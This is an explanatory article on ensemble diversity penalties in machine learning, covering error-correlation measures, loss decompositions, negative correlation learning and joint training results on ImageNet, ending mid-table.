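# Training Ensemble Members to Differ: Diversity Penalties and Their Cost in Accuracy

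## What an ensemble is and why its members should differ

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that together produce one prediction. Combining members helps when they make different mistakes, because those that get an input right can then outweigh the one that gets it wrong. In most ensembles of neural networks, these differences arise by chance, because developers start each network from its own random weights and feed it the training data in its own random order. Developers can also encourage differences deliberately with a diversity penalty, a term that raises the training loss (the number that training drives down) when members are alike. However, training that pushes a member away from the others may also push it away from the right answer. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how much accuracy members lose this way and when the ensemble gains enough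 to make up for it.

### From scores to a combined prediction

Most of this research concerns classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes first computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Language models work the same way, with one class for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary.

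The usual training loss for such a model is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. If the photograph shows a cat, a probability of 0.7 for cat gives a loss of 0.36 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes produce very large losses. In independent training, each member is trained to lower its own cross-entropy, and no term in the loss links it to the other members. Independent training is the baseline that any diversity penalty has to improve on.

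Three common ways of combining the members' outputs can give different results. Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, and three members assign cat the probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95. A majority vote returns dog, by two to one. Averaging the probabilities gives cat 0.62. Averaging the scores before softmax gives cat 0.70, because it is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling, which gives extreme probabilities more weight. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes averaging probabilities as the most frequent choice for neural networks, but notes that recent theory favours averaging scores. With either kind of averaging, the cross-entropy of the combined prediction cannot exceed the members' average cross-entropy, but voting does not guarantee this.

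### Three voters

Suppose three classifiers vote between two classes and each is wrong on 20% of inputs. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as any one classifier. If the three classifiers are identical, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, so the second and third add computation without improving accuracy.

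A majority vote can do better or worse than it does when the voters' errors are independent. If no two voters ever err on the same input, the majority is never wrong. If errors always come in pairs, with two voters wrong and the third right, the majority is wrong on 30% of inputs, which is worse than a single voter. Individual accuracy is the same in all four cases, which differ only in which inputs each voter gets wrong.

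Real models can come close to making the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 language models reached 84.3% accuracy on legal questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows which one it is before marking the answers. Still, fifteen voters with independent errors, each right only 80% of the time, would have produced a correct majority on more than 99% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents the same pattern across far more models and finds that the more accurate two models are, the more their errors tend to coincide.

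### Measuring how differently two members err

One can measure how much two members differ by running both on the same labelled inputs and counting how often both are right, only one is right, or both are wrong. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) derives a family of measures from these counts, and three of them are enough here.

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two members is right. Error correlation is the correlation between the two members' records of right and wrong answers. It is 1 when they fail on exactly the same inputs, 0 when their errors are independent, and negative when they fail together less often than they would by chance. The ratio of single to shared errors is the number of inputs that only one member gets wrong divided by the number that both get wrong. Rame and Cord (2021) use this ratio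 in *DICE*, a paper on a diversity penalty for image classifiers, and credit it to a 2003 paper by Matti Aksela.

The table works out all three measures for four invented pairs, each tested on 100 inputs.

| Pair of members | Both right | One wrong | Both wrong | Disagreement rate | Error correlation | Single-to-shared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% errors each, identical | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
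| 20% errors each, half of them shared | 70 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 0.375 | 2 |
| 20% errors each, independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 32% | 0 | 8 |
| 40% errors each, independent | 36 | 48 | 16 | 48% | 0 | 3 |

The last row is a warning. Its two members disagree more than any other pair, and the only reason is that they are worse classifiers. Their error correlation is zero, yet they fail together on 16 inputs, against 10 for the more accurate pair whose errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an identity that explains this. If the members' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their error correlation is ρ, then

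P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the shared error rate we would see if the members' errors were independent, and it grows as the members get worse. A method that lowers ρ while raising p₁ and p₂ can therefore increase shared errors. Correlation still matters a great deal when accuracy stays fixed. For error rates of 10% and 5%, Gorbett and colleagues calculate a shared error rate of 0.5% under independence and 5% at worst.

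These counts record only whether each member is right or wrong. With more than two classes, two members may both be wrong but give different answers, and the counts treat this as a shared error even though the ensemble's vote might still be right. Kuncheva and Whitaker describe another measure, based on how evenly the votes split into right and wrong, that gives its highest score to a trio in which two members are always right and the third is always wrong. The trio's vote is always right. If one of the good members is replaced with a copy of the bad one, the vote is always wrong, but the diversity score stays at its maximum. After comparing ten measures in experiments, Kuncheva and Whitaker doubted that any of them was much use for building real ensembles.

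### Chance differences and trained differences

The study of neural network ensembles goes back at least to 1990, when *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990) showed that a group of similar networks could remove some of the error left after tuning a single network. One later approach was to vary the training data. In bagging, which Breiman (1996) introduced in *Bagging Predictors*, each member learns from its own random sample of the training set. The sample is as large as the original but drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. Breiman trained 50 decision trees this way on each of eleven classification data sets and let them vote. The vote's error rate was between 6% and 77% lower than a single tree's.

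Breiman also found that bagging helps when a small change in the data produces a very different model, as it does with decision trees. With a stable method, the members are nearly alike, and their vote can be slightly less accurate than one model trained on all the data. Bagging therefore already trades some accuracy for variety, because each member learns from an inferior sample and the differences among members have to make up for that loss.

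Bagging relies on random samples to make members differ in a useful way. *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999) describes a method that builds this difference into the loss. All the networks train at the same time, and each network's error function includes a penalty on the correlation between its errors and those of the others. The aim was to make the networks' errors offset one another, which goes further than making them independent.

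With deep learning, practitioners went back to relying on chance to make members differ. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several large networks independently on the full data set and averaged their probabilities. Random starting weights and random data order were enough for good results. Bagging made the results worse. They suggest this was because a bagged sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and large networks generally do better with more data. Their method, with a recommended five networks, became the standard that researchers later tried to improve on with diversity penalties.

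Developers today therefore have two options. They can rely on incidental diversity, meaning differences that nobody trained for, whether these come from random starts, data order, network design or the habits of different companies. Or they can train the members together on a loss of the form

total loss = average of the members' own losses + w × (how alike the members are),

where the weight w sets the strength of the penalty and w = 0 brings back independent training. Proposals differ mainly in what they count as alike. Some compare the members' predictions, and others compare features, the internal numbers that a network computes on the way to its prediction.

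The two terms of this loss can conflict, because the first trains every member towards the same right answer and the second pushes the members apart. Suppose every member gives a clear photograph of a cat a 0.95 probability of being a cat. The first term has almost no room to improve, but the penalty on similar predictions is high. Unless all the members become still more certain, that penalty falls only if some of them become less sure of a correct answer. On a blurred photograph that already divides the members, the penalty may do little harm. Rame and Cord blame this conflict for the weak record of earlier penalties in deep learning, which forced strong networks to disagree about a target on which they ought to agree. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) go further and reject the goal of maximising diversity. They treat diversity as one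 quantity to balance against others, much as a statistician balances a model that is too simple against one that is too sensitive to its data.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Several penalties use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to define what makes ensemble members alike. Information theory measures information in bits, and a person gains one bit when a new fact rules out half of the remaining probability (Pinkard and Waller, 2022, *A visual introduction to information theory*).

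Entropy is the average amount of information in an outcome, or equivalently the uncertainty before anyone sees it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average extra surprise a forecaster has from believing the wrong distribution. If someone expects 90% heads from a fair coin, the extra surprise is 0.74 bits per flip. Adding the 1 bit that is unavoidable with a fair coin gives the forecaster's cross-entropy, 1.74 bits. Training uses the natural logarithm, which only changes the unit. KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the two distributions can change its value. If someone expects a fair coin and the true rate is 90% heads, the extra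 surprise is 0.53 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. If two people faithfully report the same flip of a fair coin, their reports have 1 bit of mutual information, compared with none if they watch separate coins. Correlation measures only linear dependence, so it can be zero even when mutual information is not. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has zero correlation with its own square, although the number completely determines the square. This matters for network features, which can depend on each other nonlinearly.

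The coin also shows how accuracy conflicts with diversity. Suppose two observers watch the same fair coin, and each misreports one flip in ten, independently of the other. Independent errors are as much as anyone could reasonably hope for from an ensemble, yet the observers' reports still share 0.32 bits of information because both are mostly right about the same coin. No penalty could bring that figure to zero and leave both observers 90% accurate. But someone who already knows how the coin fell learns nothing more about one observer's report from seeing the other's. Rame and Cord built their penalty on this distinction. It targets only the information that members share beyond what the correct label explains, which they call conditional redundancy.

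## How ensemble loss splits into member error and diversity

Whether it pays to push members apart depends on how their differences enter the ensemble's loss. The simplest case is one in which the members predict a number, the ensemble outputs the mean of their predictions, and the loss is squared error. For that case Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact identity:

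ensemble error = average member error − spread of the members around their mean.

### The identity for squared error

Suppose the target is 10 and two members predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The ensemble predicts the mean of 8 and 13, which is 10.5, so its squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. Each member's prediction is 2.5 away from that mean, so the spread is 2.5² = 6.25. The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread, 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25.

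To see why this always works, write y for the target, fᵢ for the prediction of member i, f̄ for the mean and M for the number of members. Each member's error splits into two parts, its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the target:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y). Averaged over the members, the cross term vanishes, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. That leaves

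(1/M) Σ(fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²,

and moving the spread to the other side gives the identity. It also holds for a weighted mean, provided the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

Since the spread is never negative, the mean is never worse than the average member, but it can be worse than the best one. If the target in the example had been 12, the members' errors would have been 16 and 1 and the ensemble's 2.25, so the second member would have done better alone. The spread would still have been 6.25, because it does not depend on the target. Krogh and Vedelsby, who call the spread "ambiguity", therefore measure it on unlabelled inputs to decide which ones to label next. In one experiment, they trained five networks to reproduce a square wave and repeatedly added to the training set whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed on most. The ensemble learned the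 wave significantly better than with randomly chosen inputs.

Under the identity, increasing disagreement among the members lowers the ensemble error if the members' own errors do not rise. Krogh and Vedelsby state this condition, which is hard to meet. They tried to increase disagreement by withholding different training examples from each network, hoping that it would grow by more than the members' errors. Withholding 40 of the 200 examples gave the same ensemble error as withholding none. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes lowered the ensemble error and sometimes raised it.

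### The diversity gap for cross-entropy

For other losses, *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) defines diversity as the members' average loss minus the loss of the combined prediction. For squared error, this diversity gap equals the spread. Some diversity penalties reward the gap directly, with an adjustable weight. By definition, ensemble loss is always average member loss minus the gap, but for losses other than squared error, the gap may not measure how much the members differ.

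With cross-entropy, the answer depends on how the ensemble combines its members. If it averages their probabilities, the gap is

(1/M) Σ ln(p̄ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that member i gives to the correct class and p̄ is the mean of these probabilities. If it averages their scores, the gap is

(1/M) Σ KL(q ‖ pᵢ),

where q is the ensemble's distribution over all the classes and pᵢ now stands for the member's whole distribution. This is the average extra surprise from believing a member when the ensemble is right. The first formula requires the correct label and the second does not.

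If two members give cat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and dog is the only other class, averaging the probabilities gives 0.70 for cat, while averaging the scores gives 0.75. The table shows the losses for each possible label, rounded to three decimals.

| Correct class | Average member loss | Ensemble loss, probabilities averaged | Gap | Ensemble loss, scores averaged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
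| Cat | 0.399 | 0.357 | 0.043 | 0.288 | 0.112 |
| Dog | 1.498 | 1.204 | 0.294 | 1.386 | 0.112 |

With averaged scores, the gap is the same in both rows because the ensemble rescales its probabilities. The geometric means of the members' probabilities are 0.671 for cat and 0.224 for dog. These add up to only 0.894, so the ensemble divides both by 0.894 to get probabilities that sum to 1. This lowers the loss by −ln 0.894 = 0.112 whichever class is correct. With averaged probabilities, the gap is nearly seven times as large when the answer is dog as when it is cat, because averaging then softens the first member's confident mistake.

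Wood and colleagues reserve the word "diversity" for the version that does not depend on the label and call the other a "dependency" term. Neither version can be negative, so neither rule can have a higher loss than the members' average loss. In the table, averaging scores does better if the animal is a cat and worse if it is a dog, so the example gives no reason to prefer either rule in general.

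### Why confident, correct answers leave no room

How much a given disagreement is worth depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes. Jeffares and colleagues show this for any loss L that one can differentiate twice. They expand each member's loss around the combined prediction f̄. The constant part is the ensemble's own loss, and the part proportional to the member's deviation cancels in the average, just as the cross term did above. What remains is the gap:

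gap = ½ Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)ᵀ H(fᵢ*) (fᵢ − f̄).

Here wᵢ is the member's weight in the average (1/M if all members count equally), and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, taken at some point fᵢ* between the ensemble's prediction and the member's. The gap is half the members' average squared distance from the ensemble, with each squared distance scaled by the curvature of the loss nearby. For squared error the second derivative is 2 everywhere, which cancels the ½ and gives the Krogh–Vedelsby spread.

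For cross-entropy with averaged probabilities, the second derivative of the loss is 1/p², where p is the probability of the correct class. It is about 1 when p is close to 1 and 100 when p is 0.1, so the same disagreement between members helps more where the ensemble is doing badly. If two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.15 and 0.25, the gap between their average loss and the ensemble's loss is 0.032. If they give it 0.85 and 0.95, the gap is only 0.0015, about a twentieth as large, even though the members are just as far apart.

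The gap also can never exceed the members' average loss, because cross-entropy cannot go below zero. If two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, their average loss is 0.010, so combining them can reduce the loss by at most 0.010. If a diversity penalty then lowers one member's probability to 0.60, the average member loss rises to 0.260, but the gap rises only to 0.031. The members are more diverse, but the ensemble's probability for the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.795 and its loss rises from 0.010 to 0.229.

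In regression, pushing members apart in the same way can be harmless. If two members both predict 10 correctly and a penalty moves them to 8 and 12, each now has a squared error of 4, but their mean is still correct. A probability cannot exceed 1, so when one member drops from 0.99 to 0.60, the other cannot rise enough to compensate. Abe and colleagues use this contrast to explain why encouraging diversity can help large regression networks but harm large classifiers, most of whose predictions are already confident and correct. They also found that most of the test images on which diversity rose sharply were ones that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly.

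The argument is somewhat weaker when the ensemble averages scores, because scores have no upper limit. With two classes, one member's probability could fall to 0.60 while the other's rose to 0.99985, and the ensemble's would stay at 0.99. The gap would grow to about 0.25, but the average member loss would grow by the same amount, so the ensemble would gain nothing.

### How much extra variance lower correlation can buy

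The identities so far describe members that already exist. To judge a training method in advance, one can treat a member's prediction on a given input as random, since it changes with the starting weights, the data order and the training sample. Let each member's prediction have variance σ², and let any two members' predictions have correlation ρ. (Unlike the error correlation in the previous section, this ρ describes how two predictions on one input vary together from one training run to the next.) The variance of the mean is 1/M² times the sum of M variances, each σ², and M(M − 1) covariances, each ρσ². This simplifies to

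variance of the mean = σ²((1 − ρ)/M + ρ).

Adding members shrinks only the first term. *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (2026) notes that the variance of a random forest, which averages many randomised decision trees, approaches ρσ² as one adds trees. Reducing it further requires lower correlation between members or members that each vary less.

The formula also gives the increase in member variance that would cancel the benefit of lower correlation. With five members and ρ = 0.5, the ensemble's variance is 0.60σ². Cutting ρ to 0.3 reduces it to 0.44σ² if σ² stays the same. If the method that lowers ρ also raises member variance, the ensemble's variance still falls as long as that rise is less than a factor of 0.60/0.44, or about 36%. The limit is about 15% for two members and approaches 67% for a very large ensemble, because averaging over more members removes more of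 the uncorrelated part of the variance, so correlation accounts for more of what remains.

These limits assume that the members' bias, their systematic error, does not change. Averaging cannot reduce bias that all the members share, and *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) shows that an ensemble of randomised models has the same bias as any one of them. If member variance rises by 20% while ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the ensemble's variance drops from 0.60 to 0.53 times the original σ². A rise in squared bias of 0.07 times the original σ² would cancel this gain.

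*Understanding Random Forests* also proves that ρ cannot be negative when the models learn from the same data and differ only in independent random seeds. Training that links the members can make ρ negative, as the 1999 work on negative correlation aimed to do, but only slightly in a large ensemble. The variance of the ensemble's average prediction cannot be negative, so ρ cannot fall below −1/(M − 1), which is −0.25 for five members and −0.01 for 101.

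### Bias, variance and diversity

If the members share the same average prediction, the expected spread is σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/M). In the five-member example, it starts at 0.40σ². At the break-even point, where ρ has fallen to 0.3 and member variance has risen by 36%, the spread has nearly doubled to 0.76 times the original σ², but the ensemble performs exactly as well as before.

Wood and colleagues build their theory on this kind of accounting. They start from the standard analysis of a single model, which splits its expected loss into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the loss that even the best possible predictor would suffer. Bias is the further loss of the model's central prediction, the one around which its predictions scatter when developers repeat the training. Variance measures that scatter. For an ensemble they prove that

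expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity,

where diversity is the expected value of the diversity gap. The combining rule has to match the loss. Squared error requires the ordinary mean and cross-entropy requires averaged scores. With averaged probabilities a similar formula holds, but its last term depends on the label.

Diversity is subtracted from the members' average bias and variance, so increasing it always lowers the ensemble's loss if those two terms stay fixed. Adding members meets that condition. When Wood and colleagues bagged more and more regression trees on Californian house prices, the trees' average bias and variance stayed constant, and the whole improvement came from diversity. Most other interventions change all three terms, so they can raise or lower the loss. On the same data, an ensemble of 30 bagged trees with unlimited depth had a mean squared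 error of 0.30, and a random forest of 30 trees had 0.28. The forest's trees individually had higher variance, but the extra diversity outweighed it. Among networks that classified handwritten digits, ensembles of small networks with 20 hidden units each were clearly more diverse than ensembles of networks with 100 units, but the ensembles of larger networks performed better because their members had much less bias and variance.

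This is why Wood and colleagues conclude that diversity should be managed rather than maximised. It also helps explain why diversity measures have a mixed record of predicting ensemble accuracy. In their experiments, diversity tracked the reduction in classification errors almost perfectly (r² above 0.99) when only the number of members changed. When they kept ten bagged trees and varied the depth, r² fell to about 0.59. A strong correlation found by adding members is therefore poor evidence that making a fixed number of members more diverse will improve accuracy.

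The theory also implies that diversity cannot exceed the members' average variance if all the members have the same design and the combining rule matches the loss. In the house-price experiments, large ensembles came close to this limit. Diversity had cancelled almost all the variance, and nearly all of the remaining error was bias. A penalty applied to such an ensemble could add diversity only by making the members more variable. The limit does not apply to members of different designs, because their systematic differences also count as diversity and can cancel some of their bias.

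### Disagreement that hurts a vote

People often combine classifiers by majority vote and judge them by 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This loss jumps from one value to the other, so it has no useful curvature, and a vote can have a higher loss than its members have on average.

Suppose three members classify a photograph as cat, cat and dog. If it shows a cat, the average member error is 1/3 and the majority is right, so voting lowers the error by 1/3. If it shows a dog, the average member error is 2/3 and the majority is wrong, so voting raises the error by 1/3. The votes are the same in both cases, so the disagreement is too. Wood and colleagues prove that under 0/1 loss, the difference between average member error and ensemble error depends on the label whatever the combining rule. *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) settles a more general question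 they had left open, showing that a loss splits cleanly into noise, bias and a label-free variance only if it is a Bregman divergence, up to a change of variables. Squared error and KL divergence meet this condition, but 0/1 loss does not.

For votes between two classes, Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, derived a formula with two diversity terms:

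vote error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity.

Good and bad diversity both count votes against the majority, as a share of all votes. Good diversity counts them on inputs where the majority is right, so the wrong votes don't affect the ensemble's answer. Bad diversity counts them where the majority is wrong, so correct votes are overruled. Brown and Kuncheva work out the best and worst arrangements for three voters who are each right 60% of the time. The middle row of the table applies the same formula to independent errors.

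| How the errors fall | Average member error | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Vote error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two voters right on 90% of inputs, none on the rest | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Independent errors | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.352 |
| One voter right on 60% of inputs, all three on the rest | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

As voters are added, the ensemble's worst-case error approaches twice the average member's error, so size alone offers no protection. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) proves that, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, adding interchangeable members never raises the expected loss. Under classification error, extra voters eventually help on inputs that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and hurt on those it would misclassify.

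Such bad arrangements seem to be rare in practice. In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) define a condition called competence, which roughly requires narrow correct majorities to be at least as common as equally narrow wrong ones. They prove that a competent ensemble's vote is at least as accurate as its average member, and they found that competence held for every task they tested, across images, text and tabular data.

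They also prove that the gain from voting depends on the ratio of the members' disagreement rate to their error rate. For a competent ensemble choosing between two classes, the relative reduction in error is at most this ratio and at least the ratio minus 1. Suppose the members err on 10% of inputs. If pairs of members disagree on 15%, the ratio is 1.5 and voting removes at least half of the errors. If they disagree on only 5%, it removes at most half. A penalty that raised disagreement from 15% to 20% but also raised member error from 10% to 16% would lower the ratio to 1.25 and raise the upper bound on the vote's error from 5% to 12%.

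## Penalties on the members' predictions

Most diversity penalties compare what the members predict. The best known of the early ones is negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao introduced in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* for networks that predict a number. It rewards the spread in the Krogh–Vedelsby identity, although it was not originally derived from that identity.

### Negative correlation learning

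Network i, one of M that train together, has the loss

½(fᵢ − y)² + β(fᵢ − f̄) Σⱼ≠ᵢ(fⱼ − f̄),

where β is the penalty strength (Liu and Yao write λ). The penalty is negative when network i is on one side of the mean and the others, taken together, are on the other side. That is always the case unless network i sits exactly on the mean, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The others' deviations must sum to −(fᵢ − f̄), so the penalty equals −(fᵢ − f̄)² and simply rewards a network for being far from the mean.

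Liu and Yao treated the mean as a constant when they differentiated this loss, which gives the gradient

(fᵢ − y) − β(fᵢ − f̄) = (1 − β)(fᵢ − y) + β(f̄ − y).

In the form on the right, each network's gradient is a weighted average of its own error and the ensemble's error, with weights 1 − β and β. In the earlier example, the target is 10 and two members predict 8 and 13, so their mean is 10.5. With β = 0 the gradients are −2 and 3, so training raises the first prediction and lowers the second. With β = 0.5 they are −0.75 and 1.75, so both predictions move towards the target more slowly. With β = 1 both gradients are 0.5, so training lowers both predictions, even though the first is already too low. Training lowers the first prediction whenever β is above 0.8.

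The mean does change when one network's prediction changes, so this is not the true gradient of the loss that Liu and Yao wrote down. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, showed that the slip was a lucky one. Apart from a constant factor, the formula is the exact gradient of

average member error − β × spread.

Negative correlation learning is therefore the Krogh–Vedelsby identity with an adjustable weight on its second term.

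Brown and colleagues also tested when the method helps. On a pharmaceutical data set of 6,912 compounds, 12 small networks trained with β set to about 0.92 had a mean squared error of 0.59, against 0.77 for 12 networks trained independently. On Boston house prices, however, the method did significantly worse than bagging and boosting, which trains members in sequence to correct earlier members' errors. Its advantage over independent training shrank as the networks grew from 2 to 12 hidden units, and it worked best with large ensembles of very simple networks.

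Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, offer a reason for this pattern by describing diversity as inverse regularisation. Regularisation restricts how flexibly a model can fit its training data, and a diversity penalty loosens that restriction for the ensemble as a whole. This should help networks that are too simple for their task but could harm networks that can already fit the noise in their data.

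Deep classifiers gave a different result. *Diversity Regularization in Deep Ensembles* (Shui, Mozafari and colleagues, 2018) applied the same penalty to the class probabilities of seven 11-layer networks, with β at only 0.1. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy hardly changed, from 70.9% without the penalty to 71.0% with it. Expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 4.3% to 2.5%. With three networks instead of seven, the penalty raised calibration error from 2.3% to 3.5%.

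### Variance and Jensen–Shannon penalties

Classifiers output whole distributions, and there are several ways to measure how far apart those are. Abe and colleagues, who trained 574 ensembles to compare such penalties, used three measures besides the diversity gap. Each serves as D in a loss of the form

average member loss − w × D.

The variance penalty, which Ortega and colleagues proposed in 2022, looks only at the probability pᵢ that each member gives to the correct class:

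D = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² / (2(M − 1) max pᵢ).

The other two use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares distributions with their average. In the version from Zhao and colleagues (2022), D is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pᵢ),

where pᵢ now stands for a member's whole distribution. D is zero when all members agree. It is large when each member is sure of a different answer, because the average is then uncertain although no member is. Mishtal and Arel (2012) instead compare each member with the average of the others:

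D = (1/M) Σ JS(pᵢ, average of the other members' distributions).

With two members, the two Jensen–Shannon penalties are identical. The table gives the measures for two members that choose between cat and dog.

| Measure | Cat at 0.9 and 0.5, answer cat | Cat at 0.9 and 0.5, answer dog | Cat at 0.99 and 0.60, answer cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity gap, probabilities averaged | 0.043 | 0.294 | 0.031 |
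| Variance | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.038 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.143 |

The last column is the harmful case from the previous section, where a penalty pulled one of two members down from 0.99 to 0.60. That raised the average member loss by 0.250, so the change lowers the training objective only if w × D is larger than 0.250. To meet this condition, w would have to exceed 8 with the diversity gap, 6.5 with the variance penalty, and only 1.8 with the Jensen–Shannon penalty. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not depend on the correct answer, and it is higher for this useless disagreement than for the disagreement in the middle column, where the ensemble benefits most.

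The variance and Jensen–Shannon measures have one practical advantage, an upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions, for example, is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss therefore has a lower limit, however large w is. The diversity gap has no upper limit, which causes problems at high penalty strengths.

### Separating only the wrong classes

In 2019, Pang and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict with accuracy by leaving the correct class out of the comparison. They designed their method, adaptive diversity promoting, to protect ensembles from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model. If the members favour different wrong answers, an alteration that pushes one member towards "dog" is less likely to push the others the same way.

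For each input, the method deletes the correct class from every member's probabilities and rescales what remains to a vector uᵢ of length 1. It then puts all the dot products uᵢ · uⱼ into a matrix G and trains on

members' cross-entropy − a × H(p̄) − b × ln det G,

where a and b are weights. The determinant of G is 1 when the vectors are at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide.

Suppose two members both give cat, the right answer, a probability of 0.7. If both give dog 0.2 and fox 0.1, the determinant is 0. If the second member swaps its figures for dog and fox, the determinant rises to 0.36. If one member gives dog 0.29 and fox 0.01 and the other does the reverse, it reaches 0.995. This kind of diversity leaves each member's cross-entropy unchanged at 0.357. Averaging the members' probabilities gives cat 0.7 in all three cases, so the ensemble does no better than its members on this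 input. Averaging their scores instead raises cat's probability from 0.70 in the first case to 0.71 in the second and 0.87 in the third, because neither wrong answer gets much probability from both members.

The entropy term brings back some of the conflict because it makes the ensemble less sure of the correct answer. Without it, a member could give cat 0.9999 and satisfy the determinant term through how it divides the remaining 0.0001, which is too small to matter. The method also needs at least as many wrong classes as members, since otherwise the vectors cannot be linearly independent and the determinant is always 0. With cat, dog and fox, it works for two members but not for three. Abe and colleagues list the method among the penalties whose reported benefits come from small networks.

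### Penalty strengths from 0 to 1 and beyond

Replacing the spread with the diversity gap extends negative correlation learning to other losses:

loss = average member loss − β × diversity gap.

This is the same as

loss = (1 − β) × average member loss + β × ensemble loss.

At β = 0, the members are trained independently. At β = 1, their individual losses drop out and only the loss of the combined prediction remains, which is joint training. Values in between mix the two. Above 1, the average member loss has a negative weight, so the total loss falls when the members' own losses rise, as long as the ensemble's loss does not rise too much.

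For regression, Brown and colleagues derived an upper limit by looking at the curvature of the loss when one network changes and the others stay as they are. The curvature is proportional to

1 − β(1 − 1/M),

which is positive only if β is below M/(M − 1). The limit is 2 for two members, 1.25 for five and 1.01 for 101. Beyond it, training has no minimum to settle in, and in their experiments the networks' weights grew out of control near this point. They noted that the loss might lose its minimum earlier, and left open whether the strict limit was 1.

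Jeffares and colleagues proved that when β is above 1, the loss has no lower bound, for any number of members and practically any loss that can grow without limit. With squared error, suppose one member's prediction rises by c and another's falls by c. The mean prediction doesn't change, so the ensemble loss stays the same, but the average member loss eventually grows in proportion to c². The total loss includes that average multiplied by 1 − β, which is negative, so the total falls without limit as c grows. Brown arrived at a limit higher than 1 by varying one member's prediction at a time, which misses this case.

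With classifiers, a single member can keep lowering the total loss at β = 1.1 by giving the correct class less and less probability. Suppose five members all give the correct class a probability of 0.99, so that the loss is 0.010 at any β. If one member's probability then drops to one in a million, the averaged probability is still 0.79, for an ensemble loss of 0.233, but the average member loss rises to 2.77. The total at β = 1.1 is 1.1 × 0.233 − 0.1 × 2.77 = −0.02, which is below the original 0.010. Every further tenfold drop in that member's probability lowers the total by another 0.046.

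### Joint training on ImageNet

At β = 1 the loss has a lower bound and is also the measure people use to judge the finished ensemble, so one might expect joint training to do better than independent training. Jeffares and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained eight kinds of network from scratch, averaged the members' probabilities and tuned the training settings for each. The table shows how often the ensemble's top prediction was correct.

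| Network | Members | Independent | Joint | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% | 5.36 |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% | 4.20 |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% | 9.81 |
| ShuffleNet V2 (half width) | 10 | 61.00% | 53.41% | 7.59 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 5 | 68.56% | 61.96% | 6.60 |
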